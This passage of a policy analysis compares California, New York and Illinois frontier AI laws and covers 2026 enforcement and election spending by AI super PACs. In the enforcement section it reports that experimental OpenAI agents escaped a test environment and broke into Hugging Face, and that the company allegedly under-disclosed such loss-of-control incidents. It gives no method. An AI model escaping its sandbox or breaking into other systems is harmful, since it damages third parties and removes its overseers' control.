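| Who must have a safety plan | All covered developers | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
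| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents | None |
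| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue threshold makes a large difference in some cases. Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue and no affiliates spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model then escapes the company's control and injures someone.

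SB 1047 would have covered the company in full, because the model exceeds both of the bill's thresholds. The company would have needed a safety plan and an audit, and before release it would have had to judge that the model posed no unreasonable risk. If the incident clearly increased the risk of critical harm, the company would have had 72 hours to report it. If a violation had caused the injury, the Attorney General could have sought up to $15 million for a first violation or $45 million for a later one, as well as damages.

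Under SB 53, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic report when it releases the model and report the incident within 15 days. It doesn't need a safety plan, and the Attorney General cannot fine it under SB 53 even if it never reports the injury. The RAISE Act requires it to report within 72 hours but also provides no fine if it doesn't. The June 2025 version of RAISE would have banned the release if the risk was unreasonable, and exposed the company to a fine of up to $10 million.

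Few companies with only $400 million in revenue can spend $150 million on training, but a well-funded startup might. Its revenue could also pass $500 million within a year, making it a large developer the following January. A victim could still sue for negligence in California or New York.

### Enforcement since January 2026

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied, and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

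In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models working as autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. That is because nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models comes closest to covering the incident, but it applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

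SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the break-in, through its clause on models that act without a user's request. The June version of RAISE had a similar clause. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Under its fairly narrow proposal, developers would monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

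California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous, and of misleading the public about this. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

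Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under it. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those included its published safety plan, breaking it would violate SB 53.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The older laws probably suited him better because they allow such orders, while SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only fines. SB 1047 would have let him seek court orders under the AI bill itself.

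OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

### Illinois and the call for a pacing agreement

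Illinois restored the requirement for third-party safety audits that California and New York had dropped. Its SB 315, written by Representative Daniel Didech and passed in 2026, was the first US law to require such audits, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies illustrates the case for audits. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety plans, but no outsider has to check that they do.

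In September 2026 Wiener, Bores and Didech wrote to the leading AI companies, asking them to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. None of the three had put this into law. Gounardes and Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen also signed the letter. It followed new reports about the OpenAI agents and came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity capability.

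The legislators called their proposal a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties would verify that they kept to it. Verification matters because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. The agreement would be voluntary, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state force a company to join. The legislators stressed that it would not replace state, federal or international action. They wanted the companies to act immediately instead of racing ahead while governments caught up.

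## The 2026 elections and the divisions among Democrats

Wiener and Bores both ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Bores lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, and Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November. AI executives, investors and employees put millions of dollars into the two races, mostly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate.

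Two networks led the spending nationally. Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI, with lighter rules than Bores or Wiener favour. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, a nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs, wants stricter safety rules and has fought attempts to override state laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million and Public First Action about $20 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

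### Bores in New York

Bores entered the race for New York's 12th district in October 2025, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide the seat. Leading the Future attacked him early. It claimed in one advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported. But the group supported the final RAISE Act, after Hochul had weakened it. According to CNBC, it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

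On 23 June, Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, beat Bores 39.1 percent to 35 percent. Published totals for AI-related spending on the race differ because reporters counted different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave figures for the two main networks. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) included other groups that favour safety rules.

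| Total | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $21 million | $13 million from the Public First network for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him | NOTUS |
| Over $23 million | All groups linked to Anthropic or OpenAI | WYSU |
| About $27 million | $19 million from all groups favouring safety rules and $8 million from Leading the Future | Rogelberg |
| Over $29 million | All AI and technology groups | WYSU |

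The $19 million probably includes $3.3 million from a super PAC that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen started. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent another $10 million supporting Lasher, who once worked for him.

Anthropic's own gifts could not legally have paid for Bores's campaign, although many news reports described the money supporting him as the company's. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million on 21 July, four weeks after the primary. It restricted both gifts to public education and policy work and barred their use to influence a candidate's election. Neither organization had mentioned the restriction on the first gift until a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

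The February gift could still have helped Bores indirectly. Tax rules bar a nonprofit of this kind from making election campaigns its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. So for each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spent on education, it could spend almost a dollar of someone else's on elections. The group doesn't disclose its other donors.

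Anthropic's staff also gave their own money, without that restriction. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that donation to the network's bipartisan super PAC in May. Employees, including Amodei, gave that super PAC a total of $3.15 million and Bores's campaign $263,000 directly, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*.

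Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. He also had the backing of Nadler and Hochul, and observers expected him to win. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

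Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). A March poll for Public First Action put Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of Lasher, after nearly $2 million of attack advertising (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). Both Calvin's account and the poll come from Bores's own side. By June, groups supporting Bores had also spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so it is unclear how much of his rise came from the backlash and how much from $19 million of favourable publicity.

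### Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener entered his race before Pelosi announced her retirement. Mission Local reported that the large crowd at Saikat Chakrabarti's campaign launch in October 2025 had alarmed Wiener. Chakrabarti, a wealthy software engineer who had worked on Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, ran to Wiener's left. So did Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors with strong union support.

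California's primaries put candidates of every party on one ballot and send the top two to the general election. In June, Wiener won 41 percent, Chan 30 percent and Chakrabarti 18 percent, although Chakrabarti had spent at least $8.8 million. Chakrabarti then backed Chan. Chan also had the endorsement of Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but Wiener won (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). He led by 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent when Chan conceded on 4 November (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

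Wiener had a large financial advantage. Campaign filings show at least $18 million of spending behind him and $5 million behind Chan (Zhou and Gilman (2026), *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). How much of this came from AI interests depends on which groups are counted. The Public First network put in $500,000, according to Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic*. Public First Action reportedly added $3 million in October (Zhou (2026), *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Together, these two sums are about a fifth of the $18 million.

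A broader count would add Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $2.1 million promoting Wiener and $2.8 million attacking Chan and Chakrabarti. Citation Needed, a tracker of technology companies' political spending, labels it an AI group. That label is debatable because two of its top donors, Larsen and the venture capitalist Garry Tan, had other interests in the race. The Intercept (2026) noted that Wiener's opposition to two proposed wealth taxes matched their priorities. Citation Needed lists no separate spending in the district by Public First, so some of Public First's money may have passed through Abundant Future. The AI-linked total was therefore between $3.5 million and $8.4 million.

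Chakrabarti said in April that this support was Wiener's "reward" for weakening his own bills after meeting AI lobbyists. In remarks reported by New India Abroad, he complained that Wiener had narrowed whistleblower protection and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, an amount he said AI companies spend every 20 minutes. Chan's campaign later called Wiener "bought and paid for by Big AI".

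Chakrabarti was largely right that SB 53 has narrower whistleblower protection and much lower maximum fines than SB 1047, but his explanation for the difference is much less convincing. Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, and Wiener needed one that Newsom would sign. Public First Action would also be an unlikely funder of weak regulation, since it campaigns for stricter rules. Anthropic did prefer SB 53 to SB 1047, but by July 2026 it was writing that "transparency alone is insufficient".

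Wiener had answered some of this in February, before Chakrabarti made the accusation. He told a Washington conference that opposition from companies such as OpenAI showed SB 53 was "actually doing something", and said mandatory audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). SB 53 had been in force for only a month by then, and he conceded it was too soon to judge its effects.

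### AI as an election issue

Most Americans distrusted AI in 2026, but few based their vote on it. Rogelberg cites a March NBC News poll in which 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39.

San Francisco may have been an exception. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reports that canvassers there were learning how to answer voters' questions about AI. But both finalists wanted to regulate it, as did both leading candidates in Manhattan, so neither district had a serious contender who didn't want AI safety rules. The candidates also differed in experience, endorsements and money. The results therefore show little about how many votes a record on AI safety gains or loses.

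The two networks' win rates are even weaker evidence. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First Action supported except Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

### Disclosure, audits or licences

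SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they handle severe risks, and the Democrats who want to go further disagree about how far. The campaign document *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) proposes a civilian federal regulator and a national disclosure law based on SB 53. AI companies would also have to publish their full "model specs", which set out how their models should behave. They could redact trade secrets, but the regulator could read the redacted parts.

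Wiener also wants Congress to set minimum safety standards, backed by independent third-party compliance checks, steep fines and federal whistleblower protection. If a company repeatedly and wilfully broke the standards, a court could halt its development work until it complied. These proposals go well beyond SB 53 and restore the principle of outside checks from SB 1047, but the platform doesn't include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

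Chakrabarti wanted a Federal AI Safety Administration that would test models and license companies to train them once the companies agreed to meet federal standards, according to Mission Local. A licence lets the regulator act before a model exists, which could matter for accidents during testing, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Under Wiener's plan, a court could stop development only after a company had broken the rules several times. The drawback of licensing is that officials must set the conditions before anyone knows what the new model can do.

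Anthropic has moved towards supporting stricter regulation. In 2024 it objected to California enforcing detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred. In July 2026 it wrote that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and ultimately slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic also wants developers to test any model that poses a catastrophic risk, publish the results, and submit them to independent evaluation. The power to block deployment that Anthropic proposes is closer to SB 1047's release ban than anything in Wiener's platform is.

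### Data centres, jobs and children

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a moratorium on new data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and water. Lasher, Chan and Chakrabarti support one. Wiener doesn't, and would instead charge new data centres a fee to expand the power grid, and would speed up approval for those that run on clean energy. *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, an article by the Phoenix Project, a group critical of Wiener, cites a University of Southern California poll in which half of California's voters favoured a moratorium.

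A moratorium would deal directly with higher electricity bills, but it would not require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Chakrabarti proposed keeping construction frozen until the companies accepted regulation. That could work if the freeze covered the whole country, since otherwise companies could build in another state.

Democrats also disagree about which AI harms to address first. Chan doubted that AI would be as transformative as many people expected, suggested that it might be a bubble, and wanted regulation to prevent mass job losses. Lasher spoke of protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment". Representative Yvette Clarke of New York has proposed rules for AI systems that affect housing, employment and credit, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). Lofgren and Khanna expressed similar priorities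 when they complained that SB 1047 neglected harms people already faced.

Wiener's federal platform is partly an answer to that complaint. Besides rules on catastrophic risk, he proposed expanded unemployment benefits, Medicare for All, a ban on addictive social media features aimed at minors, and penalties for malicious deepfakes. He would also tax AI companies and other businesses that make very large profits from AI. A candidate for Congress needs a position on all of these harms, including those he could leave to other bills as a state senator.

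Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers and supported by technology workers, also campaigns for both strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In Los Angeles, it spent about $1 million opposing the Democratic incumbent, Jimmy Gomez, and supporting Angela Gonzales-Torres, who beat him in November.

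### State laws or one federal standard

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discouraged states from regulating AI and called for a uniform national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill.

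Only Congress clearly has the power to override, or pre-empt, state laws. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, as part of a budget bill that no Democrat voted for, but the ban never became law. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC in July 2026 that state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of any federal bill.

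Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling the states to do nothing too. He doesn't object to national rules and has said that SB 53 would make a good federal standard. Carson similarly told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Leading the Future denies that it opposes state laws and points to its support for the final RAISE Act. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong a federal law should be before it replaces state laws.

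Congress could also let states keep stricter rules. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". He noted that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill whose privacy standards would set a floor that states could exceed. A similar floor for AI would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which is the industry's main complaint.

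The other California Democrats who criticised SB 1047 have less clear positions. Newsom's signing message for SB 53 favoured aligning with federal standards but not lowering the bar, which is close to Lieu's view. Lofgren, who won re-election in November, argued in 2024 that California should leave the matter to Congress. She and Khanna both voted against the 2025 budget bill, but it contained so much else that their votes are weak evidence of their views on pre-emption.

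### Whether to rely on Democratic champions

AI safety advocates disagree about how much to invest in politicians like Bores and Wiener. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argued that AI companies were trying to destroy Bores to persuade other politicians that regulating AI was "political suicide". On this view, a donation to Bores also protected legislators elsewhere, who would be more willing to write strong bills if they expected help against industry attacks. Carson promised such help from Public First Action in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, saying that no official who backed AI safeguards would "stand alone".

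Molly White, the technology critic who runs Citation Needed, doubted that electing Bores would have done much for legislation, because a junior member of Congress has little influence. But she agreed that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates, and thought the winning side would use its victories as a threat. Leading the Future can therefore use even Bores's narrow defeat to warn other candidates, although the winner also supported the RAISE Act. Public First's network spent $13 million on the race, and Kovacevich, whose group opposed SB 53, thought the network had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

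The other objection is that a cause associated with one party will struggle in Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties. Stewart argues that protecting children and workers, and keeping advanced technology from China, are not partisan aims. Public First Action has announced a $15 million campaign for four Republicans in Congress, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Leading the Future has also helped another of the four, Representative Byron Donalds, in his campaign for governor of Florida.

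The network's spending was already less partisan than the Bores race made it look. Citation Needed's *Public First* recorded $23.3 million in spending by the summer, with 67 percent supporting Democrats and 28 percent supporting Republicans. Excluding the $13.2 million for Bores, the network had spent $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans.

Republicans who champion AI safety laws face pressure from their party's leaders, as Fiefia did in Utah. He refused to back down, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign, and won his state Senate primary in June. Democrats wrote the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so advocates have good reason to keep supporting Democrats in those states. But because Scalise insists on federal pre-emption, advocates who want to keep those laws also need Republicans in Congress willing to vote against their leaders.
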